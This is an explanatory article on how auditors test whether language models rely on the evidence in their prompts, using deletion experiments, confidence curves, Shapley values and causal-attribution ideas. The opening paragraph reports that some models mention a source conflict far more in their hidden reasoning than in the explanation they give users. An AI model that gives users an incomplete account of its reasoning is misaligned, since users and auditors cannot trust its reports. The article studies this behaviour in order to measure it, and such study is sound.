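A model that keeps its answer may also have read the text and judged it wrong. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that models adopted the text's answer in most cases, but least often on a dataset with openly false claims. Models that pointed out the conflict were more likely to keep their own answer. Some models mentioned the conflict much more often in their written reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. An auditor who sees only the final answer could mistake a model's rejection of the text for a failure to read it.

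Invented facts avoid the conflict. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) tested a method that stores documents in a model's weights, using pairs of passages that were identical except for one name, number or date, which had a different made-up value in each copy. The same pairs would work in a prompt. If a model gives the matching value for each copy, it is very unlikely to be relying on parametric knowledge. However, this shows only that the model *can* use the text. It may still rely on its own knowledge when the passage is about something familiar.

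### Removing one needed example

Another approach is to choose tasks that should require no outside knowledge. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives an average of 16 phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, which are supposed to contain everything the student needs to translate new phrases.

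The researchers removed one example at a time and estimated the damage with what they call the Question Damage Score:

*D*_Q(*j*) = the number of questions that need a word found in example *j* and in no other example.

A question counts as needing a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains *hoti* ("is"). Two of the eight questions need that word, so the third example scores 2. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scored above zero.

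For each puzzle, the researchers ran separate tests in which they removed the example with the highest score, a random example, or all the examples. They told the models to rely only on the puzzle and to answer "N/A" if it didn't contain enough information. The table shows each model's average accuracy. Abstentions count as wrong when all the examples are present or only one is missing.

| Model | All examples | Highest-scoring example removed | No examples |
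|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.662 | 0.270 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.173 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.293 | 0.151 |

Removing all the examples shows that they matter a great deal, but the models can still answer some questions without them. Some of the languages, such as Welsh, Swedish and Turkish, are common enough that the models probably know them. The puzzles are also available online, so the models may have seen the answers in training.

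Removing one example had much less effect, and only Gemini's fall was statistically significant. The fall should be small, because few questions depend on any one example. In the Pali puzzle, for instance, at most two of the eight answers should be lost, and the average includes all the questions that don't need the missing word. The auditor learns more by looking separately at the questions that do need it. Gemini got seven of the eight Pali questions right both before and after losing the example with *hoti*, so it must have correctly answered at least one of the two that needed the word. It could have learned the puzzle or some Pali during training, or guessed that a sentence about a king and a village's god was missing the word "is".

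The models usually answered even when an example was missing. Across the 106 puzzles with one example deleted, GPT-5.4 left 2 unanswered, Gemini 6 and Claude 30. In 15 of these 38 cases the model had also left the intact puzzle unanswered, so the deletion accounted for none of GPT-5.4's abstentions, 2 of Gemini's and 21 of Claude's. Claude's 21 were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so they weren't related to how much damage the deletion had done. With no examples at all, GPT-5.4 left 10 of the 53 puzzles unanswered, Claude 4 and Gemini none. An auditor therefore can't take an answer as a sign that the model had enough evidence.

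The score counts only whole words, so it can exaggerate the damage when a student could rebuild a missing word from parts of others. Majmudar and Filatova therefore also asked the models to judge whether the shortened puzzles were still solvable. In 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as high on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.70 on the original to 0.90 on the shortened version.

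The figure of 21 overstates how often Gemini managed without evidence it needed. Its score didn't change on 14 of these puzzles, and on one of those it got every question wrong both times. A puzzle can also count as "unsolvable" after losing one example, even if most of its questions can still be answered. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the seven improvements may be luck. They don't claim to know whether the models used memory, general knowledge of languages or clever inference, and they suggest newly written puzzles in extinct languages as one way to find out.

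## Does confidence fall steadily as evidence is withdrawn?

The models in the linguistics test rarely abstained after losing an example they needed, so an auditor learns little from seeing a model answer. The model's confidence is more useful if it falls as evidence is withdrawn. But even an ideal reasoner's confidence would fall steadily only under certain conditions.

### What an ideal reasoner would do

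An ideal reasoner updates its confidence by Bayes' rule. For a yes/no question, and for pieces of evidence that are independent of one another given the true answer, the rule is a sum:

log-odds with the evidence = log-odds without it + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ.

The weight *w*ᵢ is positive if item *i* supports the answer and negative if it counts against it. Suppose a reasoner starts at even odds and reads three items with weights of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 (invented numbers). Its confidence is 0.82. Deleting the item that counts against the answer raises its confidence to 0.92. Deleting the strongest supporting item instead lowers it to 0.38, so the reasoner prefers the opposite answer.

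Deleting a duplicate report should not change confidence, because the second copy adds no information. Many real sources are only partly independent, such as two news articles that draw partly on the same press release. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives the exact weight of three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. The confidence levels below follow from the paper's weights if the reasoner starts at even odds.

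| Correlation between the reports' errors | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 (copies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of all three, where one report counts as 1 | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| Confidence with all three | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Confidence with one | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Deleting two of the three reports should therefore lower confidence by 0.21 if they are independent and not at all if they are copies.

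An ideal reasoner's confidence never rises as evidence is removed if every deleted item supports the answer, given the evidence that remains, and the auditor tracks the same answer throughout. For confidence to fall at every step, each item must also add something that the remaining items lack.

Withdrawing evidence may raise an ideal reasoner's confidence on a single question, but not its average confidence in its preferred answer. With the full evidence, the reasoner could always ignore the extra part, so losing that part can't make it more accurate on average. Its average confidence equals its accuracy and therefore can't rise either. This assumes that the reasoner knows evidence is missing and that the auditor chose the deletions without regard to their content.

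### Steps in the wrong direction

Muhamath (2026), in *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, tested a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 176 questions about the colour, identity, material or shape of an object in a photograph. Muhamath covered 0, 25, 50, 75 and then 100% of the area around the object with a grey rectangle, and recorded the model's answer and the average log-probability of its tokens.

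As expected, the model became less accurate and less confident on average as evidence was withdrawn. Accuracy fell from 0.642 to 0.358, and the average log-probability fell from −0.318 to −0.570, which corresponds to a drop in typical token probability from 0.73 to 0.57. Matched control removal had almost no effect on accuracy, so the loss of the object explains the decline.

The individual curves were much less orderly. Muhamath counts a violation whenever confidence rises after the rectangle grows. If *R*ᵢ,ₖ is the confidence for question *i* at dose *k*, and *N* is the number of questions, then

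violation rate = (1/4*N*) Σᵢ Σₖ 1[*R*ᵢ,ₖ₊₁ > *R*ᵢ,ₖ],

where the bracket counts 1 for a rise and 0 otherwise, and the 4 is the number of steps per question. Confidence rose in 307 of the 704 steps, a rate of 0.436. At least one rise occurred in 162 of the 176 trajectories, or 92%.

The 92% figure adds little to the 43.6% figure. A trajectory fails if confidence rises at any of its four steps, so if each step had an independent 43.6% chance of a rise, about 90% of trajectories would fail. Neither rate measures how much confidence rises. When Muhamath masked an irrelevant area of the same size, confidence hardly changed, but small fluctuations gave a violation rate of 0.528, which is worse than the rate for masking the object. A score that never changed would have a perfect rate of zero. Muhamath therefore recommends reporting the size of the change alongside the rate. Muhamath also doesn't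 treat every violation as an error, because a partial mask can hide something distracting.

The model could also change its answer. In one example, it switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, and its confidence then rose again under full masking. Such a rise doesn't break the rule for an ideal reasoner, because it concerns a different answer.

Some of the rises are probably noise. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording the request for a confidence score changed the score by at least 0.2 for 4.0 to 9.1% of answers. An auditor can estimate this noise by repeating the test at the same dose and count only the rises that exceed it.

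Models also struggle on tasks designed so that confidence should move in one direction. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a series of useful hints about a secret object or city. They measured the trend in confidence with Kendall's tau. This is the number of pairs of turns in which confidence rose minus the number in which it fell, divided by the total number of pairs, so a value of 1 means that confidence rose at every turn. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence on the city task showed almost no trend, with a tau of −0.07. Tau was 0.69 when they instead measured the probability the model gave to the hints being sufficient to establish its answer.

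Confidence in such a test could rise simply because the conversation gets longer. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by replacing a hint with a filler exchange, in which the model asks whether this is a valid hint and the user says yes. The question about sufficiency distinguished real hints from filler better than the other measures did.

### A straight line from four sudden drops

An average curve can fall steadily even if no individual curve does. In this invented example, confidence in each of four answers drops from 1.0 to 0.5 in a single step, but at a different dose:

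| Share of evidence removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Question B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Question C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Question D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

Mean confidence falls in a straight line, but each answer may depend on a single decisive sentence, which the auditor happened to delete early for one question and late for another. The mean alone therefore doesn't show that the model weighs all the evidence and loses a little confidence with each piece removed.

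Sudden changes like these do occur. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) tested models on questions that require facts from three paragraphs. The models almost never answered correctly until they saw the paragraph containing the final fact, even when they had the other two. On such a question, confidence that climbs gradually with each paragraph is a fault. An auditor should therefore plot the individual curves, or at least report the dose at which each one first drops by a fixed amount.

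### Which response to record

Measures of confidence can move in different directions in the same experiment. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with 6. One prompt asked for an answer and a confidence score, and another asked only for a letter so that Ortiz could read off the probability of each option. The entropy of these probabilities measures how evenly they are spread, from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (equal for all five).

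| Response | 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| *Prompt asking for a confidence score* | | |
| Accuracy | 76.4% | 72.6% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.832 | 0.804 |
| Answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more | 64.1% | 54.8% |
| *Prompt asking for a letter* | | |
| Accuracy | 82.4% | 81.3% |
| Average probability of the top option | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| Average entropy | 0.298 | 0.282 |

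Stated confidence fell slightly, while the other two measures showed the model becoming slightly more certain. The fall doesn't show in the median stated confidence, which was 0.9 in both conditions because the model mostly used a few round numbers. But the share of answers with stated confidence at or above 0.9 fell by over 9 percentage points.

Ortiz concludes that confidence doesn't track the available evidence, since a 67% cut in frames lowered stated confidence by only 3.3%. This comparison understates how closely confidence tracked the evidence, because frames from a short video repeat much of the same information, as Ortiz acknowledges, and accuracy fell by only 3.8 points. An ideal reasoner's confidence would have fallen by about as much as its accuracy, and the model's confidence fell by 2.8 points.

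Ortiz also ran a harder test, with all six frames taken from the first half of the video. With the letter prompt, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the probability of the top option fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. This is better evidence that confidence responded too little, although with 300 questions some of the gap may be due to chance.

The auditor must also decide which answer's confidence to track. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), the medical model MedGemma's confidence in the answer it chose rose from 57 to 95 out of 100 when the mammogram was blank or absent, while its confidence in the correct label fell to 10 or below. The same experiment therefore produces a rising or a falling curve, depending on which answer is tracked. Zhang and colleagues found a more consistent trend when they measured confidence in the correct answer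 instead of the model's current guess.

A test of reliance usually works best when it tracks the model's confidence in the answer it gave with all the evidence present. The test is about the support for that answer, and the answer stays the same at every dose. If a model doesn't reveal its probabilities, the auditor can name the original answer and ask the model how likely it is to be right.

Averaging token probabilities over a long output can also overstate a model's confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models searching for information over many steps copy much of what they write, and assign high probabilities to the copied text. In two tests of the open model GPT-OSS, 82 to 92% of the tokens were copied, so impossible questions still received 82 to 97% of the peak confidence score. Measuring only the tokens of the final answer would avoid this.

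### Confidence with no evidence left

A model with no evidence can spread its probability very unevenly over the options, as Khan and Allan Kevin T (2026) show in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* They studied Laya, a small model that picks from a list of options without generating text. By default it reads at most 512 tokens and drops the rest without warning. The researchers placed the decisive passage at different points in 1,800-token documents, some within the part the model read and some beyond it. They tested the released version and two versions they had trained further.

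| Version | Accuracy, passage read | Accuracy, passage cut off | Confidence, passage read | Confidence, passage cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 38.5% | 26.4% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Trained further on short texts | 40.8% | 27.2% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Trained further on long documents too | 68.4% | 27.2% | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Random guessing would have been right 27.0% of the time. The released version's flat confidence is not very informative on its own, because it used the passage poorly even when it could read it. The version trained on long documents is a clearer case, because its accuracy fell 41 points when the passage was cut off, while its confidence fell by only 0.05.

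With no evidence, the models tended to give a default answer. The released version gave the same answer to the sentiment question for 90.7% of the documents without evidence, and the version trained on short texts did so for all of them. This may be reasonable, because a document that contains only notices about room bookings and badge rules expresses no sentiment, and "neutral" would be a fair description of it. Unlike the ideal reasoner described earlier, the model can't detect that a passage is missing.

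A model's default answer, the one it favors without evidence, distorts dose-response curves because confidence falls less when the original answer matches the default. In an invented example, a model with no scan gives "healthy" a probability of 0.80 and "diseased" 0.20, and a clear scan of either kind raises the probability of the right answer to 0.90. Removing the scan lowers confidence by 0.70 for a diseased patient but only 0.10 for a healthy one, even though the model may have used both scans equally well. An auditor should therefore measure every option's probability with no evidence, and report separately the questions whose original answer matches the default.

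### Weighing evidence or counting text

A model can also lose confidence because it has fewer documents, even if the deleted ones contained nothing new. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave open models conflicting records about a claim and measured the probability the models assigned to each side. Across six models, presenting four copies of a record instead of one moved the probability by 9 to 52 percentage points towards the side it supported. Deleting the copies one at a time would probably reverse this shift, so the confidence curve would fall even though no information was lost.

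The probability can rise even without exact copies. When the researchers took 160 words from a single document and presented them as four records instead of one, it rose by 10 to 33 points, although the words and their order were the same. A reader who doesn't know that the four records share a source might reasonably give them more weight. But part of the effect came from the formatting, because four records also have more headers and labels. When the researchers held the number of headers, labels and tokens constant, the probability still rose in all 16 comparisons, but by only 0.6 to 13 points.

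Telling a model that reports share a source helps in some cases. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two small models judging news claims accepted far more false ones when given three reports instead of one. They ignored a note that the reports shared one source, but Gemini 2.5 Pro took it into account.

Recent models can combine reports into a probability almost perfectly when they have the necessary numbers. Shao and colleagues gave models the reliability of each report and the correlation between reports, then asked for a probability. They also tested an instruction to count each source only once, which is correct for copies but discards evidence when reports are independent. On independent reports, the instruction increased the error of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by almost exactly the amount that following the rule would add to a correct answer, which implies that their answers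 without it were nearly exact. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also got worse on independent reports but improved on copies, so it had probably been counting copies as new evidence. Real documents rarely include such numbers, so the larger models may do less well outside this test.

Deleting counter-evidence also helps distinguish weighing from counting, because a model that weighs evidence should then become more confident. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models up to 16 experimental results about a biological hypothesis and recorded how each one changed the model's stated probability. On average, every model raised its probability after a supporting result, lowered it after a refuting one, and changed it only slightly after an inconclusive one. This is good evidence that the models responded to the content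 of the results. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), however, the model tested lowered its confidence by about 4.8 points when information was missing but didn't respond properly to conflicting evidence.

The size of the changes was less sensible than their direction. All the models that Igoe and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to overreact. An untrained Qwen3 model answering without a reasoning step overreacted most, with updates about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. A steep curve may therefore reflect overreaction to each result rather than strong evidence.

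The position of evidence also matters. In the most accurate model that Igoe and colleagues trained, earlier results counted for more, enough to move a probability of 50% to about 56%. When two contradictory passages about sentiment were next to each other, Laya instead followed the later one in 68% of cases. It also did much better when a single decisive passage came first (60.5% correct) than when 100 tokens of irrelevant text preceded it (38.4%). Deleting that irrelevant text would probably have improved its answers.

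Averaging over orders can hide these effects. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, four independent records influenced Qwen3-8B 4 points less, on average, than the same text merged into one record. That average combined a gain of 41 points in one order with a loss of 50 in the other. An auditor should shuffle the evidence, repeat the deletions, and report the results for each order as well as the mean.

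### Training confidence to follow the evidence

If a model's confidence doesn't follow its evidence, a developer can train something that does. Muhamath left the vision-language model unchanged and trained a simple linear formula to predict from its internal activity, confidence and entropy whether its answer was correct. Training also penalised the formula whenever its score *g* failed to fall by at least 0.05 from one dose to the next:

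penalty = Σᵢ Σₖ max(0, 0.05 − [*g*ᵢ,ₖ − *g*ᵢ,ₖ₊₁]).

The penalty reduced the violation rate only from 0.330 to 0.303. Most of the improvement on the original 0.436 came from training the formula to predict correctness. The new score was also worse at identifying which answers to trust. Among the highest-scoring half of the answers, 35.9% were wrong, compared with 27.3% when Muhamath used the model's own confidence.

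In SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation), Li and colleagues require confidence to match the model's chance of answering correctly with the evidence it currently has, and to change by as much as that chance changes. They don't require confidence to be monotone. The requirement on changes is necessary because a model could be well calibrated overall while ignoring the evidence, by reporting each question's average success rate at every dose. Its confidence curves would then all be flat.

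For each question, the researchers prepare several versions with different pieces of evidence. The model answers each version ten times, and the share of correct answers is the training target. The researchers then show a copy of the model the same evidence and ask whether it is enough to answer correctly. The copy can choose "A" to answer now or "S" to seek more information. The confidence score is the probability of "A" relative to "S", and the copy is trained until this score predicts the target.

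One case involves a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder. An X-ray shows that the bowel is obstructed, but only a biopsy confirms the cause.

| Evidence shown | History | History and X-ray | History, X-ray and biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Confidence before training | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Confidence after training | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

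After training, the model was still too confident without the biopsy, but it was no longer certain. Across four models and three datasets, SuffiCE reduced the average squared error of the confidence score by 20 to 60%.

The three-paragraph questions are a better test of whether confidence depends on content, because the researchers replaced missing paragraphs with irrelevant ones to keep the number constant. In one type of question, each paragraph supplies a fact needed to use the next. With only the first two relevant paragraphs, the success rate was 0.06. The untrained model's confidence was 0.71, apparently because the model counted relevant paragraphs without checking whether they completed the chain. After training, its confidence was 0.16 with the same paragraphs and rose when the final paragraph replaced one of them.

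### What a trained curve reveals about the answer

Neither method changes how the original model answers, so a confidence curve that falls more steadily gives no reason to think that the answers depend more on the evidence than before. In Muhamath's experiment, a program that measured the area of the grey rectangle could produce a perfectly monotone curve without using any information from the model. Muhamath's formula, however, uses the model's internal activity. Its success suggests that this activity contains some information about the missing object, but the answer may not have depended on that information.

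Li and colleagues trained Qwen models to predict how often a different model, Kimi K2.6, would answer correctly. The largest Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, was at least as accurate as Kimi's own trained estimates on all three datasets, although it was never given Kimi's answers. Qwen's confidence curve shows that it uses the evidence to predict Kimi's success, but the curve can't show how Kimi reached any particular answer.

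The situation is different when the trained probability is itself the answer. Igoe and colleagues trained a model to state the probability that a hypothesis is true, and its curve describes the process an auditor would want to examine. In the retinal study described at the start, the second training method also changed the answering model. In these cases, a model may learn to react only to the kind of removal used in training, so it helps to test it with another kind. When Muhamath replaced the grey rectangles with blur, the penalty still lowered the formula's violation rate from 0.449 to 0.402, but the model's own confidence had a rate of 0.421 without any training.

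The success rates that SuffiCE uses as training targets may be its most useful part for an auditor. They come from the original model's answers to the same question with different evidence, so they form a dose-response record that the confidence training hasn't altered.

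## Why can an answer survive the loss of the evidence behind it?

A dose-response curve can stay flat even though the model relied on the evidence, and this kind of false negative has three main causes. The same information may appear elsewhere in the input, so deleting one copy leaves another. The model may switch to a source it wasn't using before, such as what it learned in training. Later parts of the network may also make up for a weaker signal from earlier parts.

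### Two sentences that each suffice

Suppose a model reads a report on a drug trial and must decide whether the trial met its main goal. Sentence A gives the answer, and sentence B repeats it in different words. The confidence figures in this example are invented.

| Sentences in the prompt | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "yes" (illustrative) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

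Deleting sentence A or sentence B alone causes a drop of 0.02, so neither would seem to matter much in a leave-one-out test. Deleting both causes a drop of 0.42. An auditor who deletes A and then B sees a drop of 0.02 followed by a drop of 0.40, and could conclude that B matters twenty times as much as A, even though the drops differ only because B was deleted second.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging over every order of removal. With two sentences there are two orders, so the value for A is

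½ × (0.92 − 0.90) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.21,

and B gets the same. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists the properties that single out this way of dividing credit. Two of them are easy to see here: the shares add up to the total effect (0.42), and sentences that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares.

It is tempting to read 0.21 as the amount of confidence the model took from sentence A. But no single deletion in this example costs 0.21, and models that use the two sentences very differently can produce the same value:

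| How the sentences work (illustrative) | Cost of deleting one from the full prompt | Gain from adding one to an empty prompt | Shapley value of each | Cost minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.38 |
| Each adds its own share | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| The model needs both | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.21 | +0.38 |

For two sentences, the Shapley value is the average of the loss from removing a sentence when both are present and the gain from adding it when neither is. Averaging hides the difference between the loss and the gain, which shows redundancy. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes the same point with a short proof. Two models that always give identical outputs each get a Shapley value of ½, although the group would lose nothing without one of them.

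Leave-one-out has the opposite fault. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers three AI agents that all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent zero, whereas the Shapley value gives each a third of the points. The Shapley value is the better guide to whether a source could have contributed, but neither method shows which source the model used.

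### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have a similar problem with causes. In 1973, David Lewis proposed a theory of causation based on what would have happened otherwise. In its simplest form, the but-for test, one event is a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains that Lewis later revised the theory substantially because of doubts about how it handled backup causes.

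The standard counterexample to the but-for test is a forest fire. Lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. Removing only one of them would not have prevented the fire, so by the but-for test neither is a cause. This is called overdetermination, and sentences A and B may be a case of it.

One solution is to test for dependence under changed circumstances. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains that the fire does depend on the lightning if the arsonist drops no match, and so counts both the lightning and the match as causes. Joseph Halpern's revised definition, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), instead treats the two together as the cause. An auditor can apply the first idea to text by deleting A from a prompt that already lacks B, and the second by treating A and B as a single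 piece of evidence.

In preemption, the second possible cause is only a backup. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. A model behaves like this if it takes its answer from sentence A and uses B, or its parametric knowledge, only when A is missing. An unchanged answer after deleting A therefore doesn't show that the model ignored A, because the deletion also brings the backup into use.

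The four confidence figures can't distinguish a model that uses both sentences from one that uses A and keeps B as a backup. To help tell them apart, the auditor can rewrite A to report that the trial failed and leave B alone. A model that keeps B as a backup should then answer "no", while one that uses both should become less certain. The result isn't conclusive, since a model may notice the contradiction and decide that one sentence is more believable.

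Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies these ideas to the parts of neural networks. Researchers often disable one part at a time, so they can miss parts that do the same job. Mueller notes that this may not happen everywhere, because several causes of one output often add up, and each then still has a measurable effect. Nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination inside a large language model. Repetition in a prompt is much easier to establish, because the auditor can read the text.

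### Silent evidence loss

Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, studied how often answers survive the loss of a supporting sentence when a program shortens the prompt to save computation. A common check on these programs is whether the model gives the same answer before and after the prompt is shortened. Lei and Liu call it silent evidence loss when the answer stays the same even though the prompt has lost evidence for it.

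Their example is an American travel guide that tells drivers to keep to the right. If the program drops that sentence, a model asked which side to drive on may still answer "the right" because that is its default. The loss becomes visible only when a second model with a different default reads the shortened guide and answers "the left".

The main experiment used 2,414 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, where people had marked the supporting sentences. For each question, the researchers made two versions of the text, one without a supporting sentence and one without a different sentence from the same paragraph. The second deletion is a strict matched control because both deleted sentences had exactly the same number of tokens. Four open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions, although not every question had a suitable control for every model.

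In earlier data that the researchers used to develop the method, 63 to 78% of pairs kept the same answer after both deletions. This percentage isn't a false-negative rate, because the sentences people mark as supporting an answer may not all be necessary, and a model can give the same wrong answer each time. On another dataset, MuSiQue, the researchers compared the full text with an unanswerable version and a control version of the same length. When a model gave the same answer to all three, it was right only 15 to 29% of the time. A model that answers wrongly when it has the evidence probably didn't take its answer from that evidence.

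When models had answered a MuSiQue question correctly from the full text, they gave the same answer 18.3 to 22.4% of the time after the text could no longer support it. Parametric knowledge may not be the main explanation. In the main experiment, Lei and Liu looked at 751 unchanged answers for which the deletion had removed the only mention of the answer or of a linking fact. The models could answer correctly without any text in only 87 of these cases. The other answers may have come from remaining clues or from guesses, and some were wrong to begin with.

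SELD, which stands for Silent Evidence Loss Detector, looks for a trace of the deletion in the answers the model didn't give. Just before it answers, a language model assigns a log-probability to every token in its vocabulary. If **ℓ**_O is the list of these values for the original text and **ℓ**_X the list for the edited text, then

SELD = 1 − correlation(**ℓ**_O, **ℓ**_X).

The score is zero if the pattern of preferences stays the same, even if the model becomes more or less confident overall. Lei and Liu used only pairs in which the answer had not changed. They tested whether this score was higher for the supporting deletion than for its control, which would happen half the time by chance.

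| Signal | Supporting deletion scored higher |
|---|---|
| SELD | 82.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities | 70.3% |
| Fall in the log-probability of the original answer | 53.9% |

Jensen–Shannon divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it depends mostly on the most likely tokens. The last row is more worrying for auditors, because ContextCite and leave-one-out tests also track the probability of the original answer. This measure did poorly partly because the pairs were selected for having unchanged answers, which excludes many of the large falls in probability. In a second experiment, Lei and Liu removed supporting words from prompts that a real compression program had shortened by half. Across all answers, including those that changed, the fall in log-probability identified the removal of supporting words in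 75.0% of cases, compared with 83.2% for SELD.

SELD kept most of its signal when the researchers left out the 1,000 most probable tokens, and its detection rate stayed at about 82%. The deleted sentence had therefore affected the probabilities of words that the model would almost never have chosen.

This is good evidence that the sentence affected the model's output, but weaker evidence that the answer relied on it. A sentence about a river may change the probabilities of many river-related words without contributing to the answer. A program that only compared the question with the deleted text, without running the model under test, came within 7.0 percentage points of SELD. Supporting sentences are evidently easy to recognise by topic, so some of SELD's success may come from detecting which sentences are relevant rather than which ones the model used.

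SELD also needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, so it can't be used on most commercial models. When an answer changes, comparing the answers works better than SELD, and Lei and Liu recommend using both checks.

### Compensation inside the network

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Attention layers combine information from different words, and MLP layers then process the result at each position. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled individual layers in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They disabled an attention layer by replacing its output with its output from a different prompt.

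The answer's score fell by less than the layer's contribution. A later attention layer often increased its support for the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. The researchers named the first response after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads. Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

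*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports similar compensation in several families of models reading ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda disabled single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. In some cases the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from normalisation, a step that rescales the network's internal signal and so amplifies what remains when one part is removed. They doubted that a single mechanism could explain the rest.

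Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that an answer can survive the loss of its evidence without any backup switching on. In an invented example, one component adds 2.0 to the score for "true", and a later component, which they call a counterweight, always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds, so the net contribution is 1.2. If a researcher disables the first component, the subtraction of 0.8 disappears too. The score falls by 1.2 instead of 2.0, which looks like repair, but the counterweight is following the same rule as before.

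To test this, they changed the signal in one or two important neurons by varying amounts while four models judged statements true or false. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 responded reliably in proportion, 52 as counterweights and 16 by reinforcing the signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at doses in between fairly well. But they studied only one task and chose components associated with words for truth and falsity, so other kinds of compensation may work differently.

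Opposition between layers seems common in normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of the seven model families they examined, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

Compensation may also depend on a model's size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied six models from one family, disabling attention heads that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence. They compared the models at the same direct loss, a drop of 0.5 logits in the right name's lead over the wrong one. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated for the full loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 logits of the loss reached the output. The trend may not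 hold for other sentences or larger models, since the test sentences all followed a few templates and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards.

These experiments disabled parts of the network and left the prompt intact, so their results don't carry over directly to deleted evidence. If deleting a sentence switches off the first component in the invented example, the fall of 1.2 correctly measures the sentence's effect on the score, because the counterweight would have cancelled the other 0.8 anyway. This kind of compensation mainly misleads researchers who want to know what a particular component does. It could hide reliance on a sentence if later layers switched to another source once the sentence was gone, but that is the same problem as a backup in the prompt or in the model's memory.

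### Remedies and their cost

The most direct remedy for redundancy is joint removal, in which the auditor deletes every sentence that contains the same information. An ordinary dose-response test also removes every copy if it continues until no evidence is left, but a test that stops early can miss the drop in the curve. Finding the copies is difficult, since even a prompt with 20 sentences has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Larger deletions also disturb the prompt more and need larger controls.

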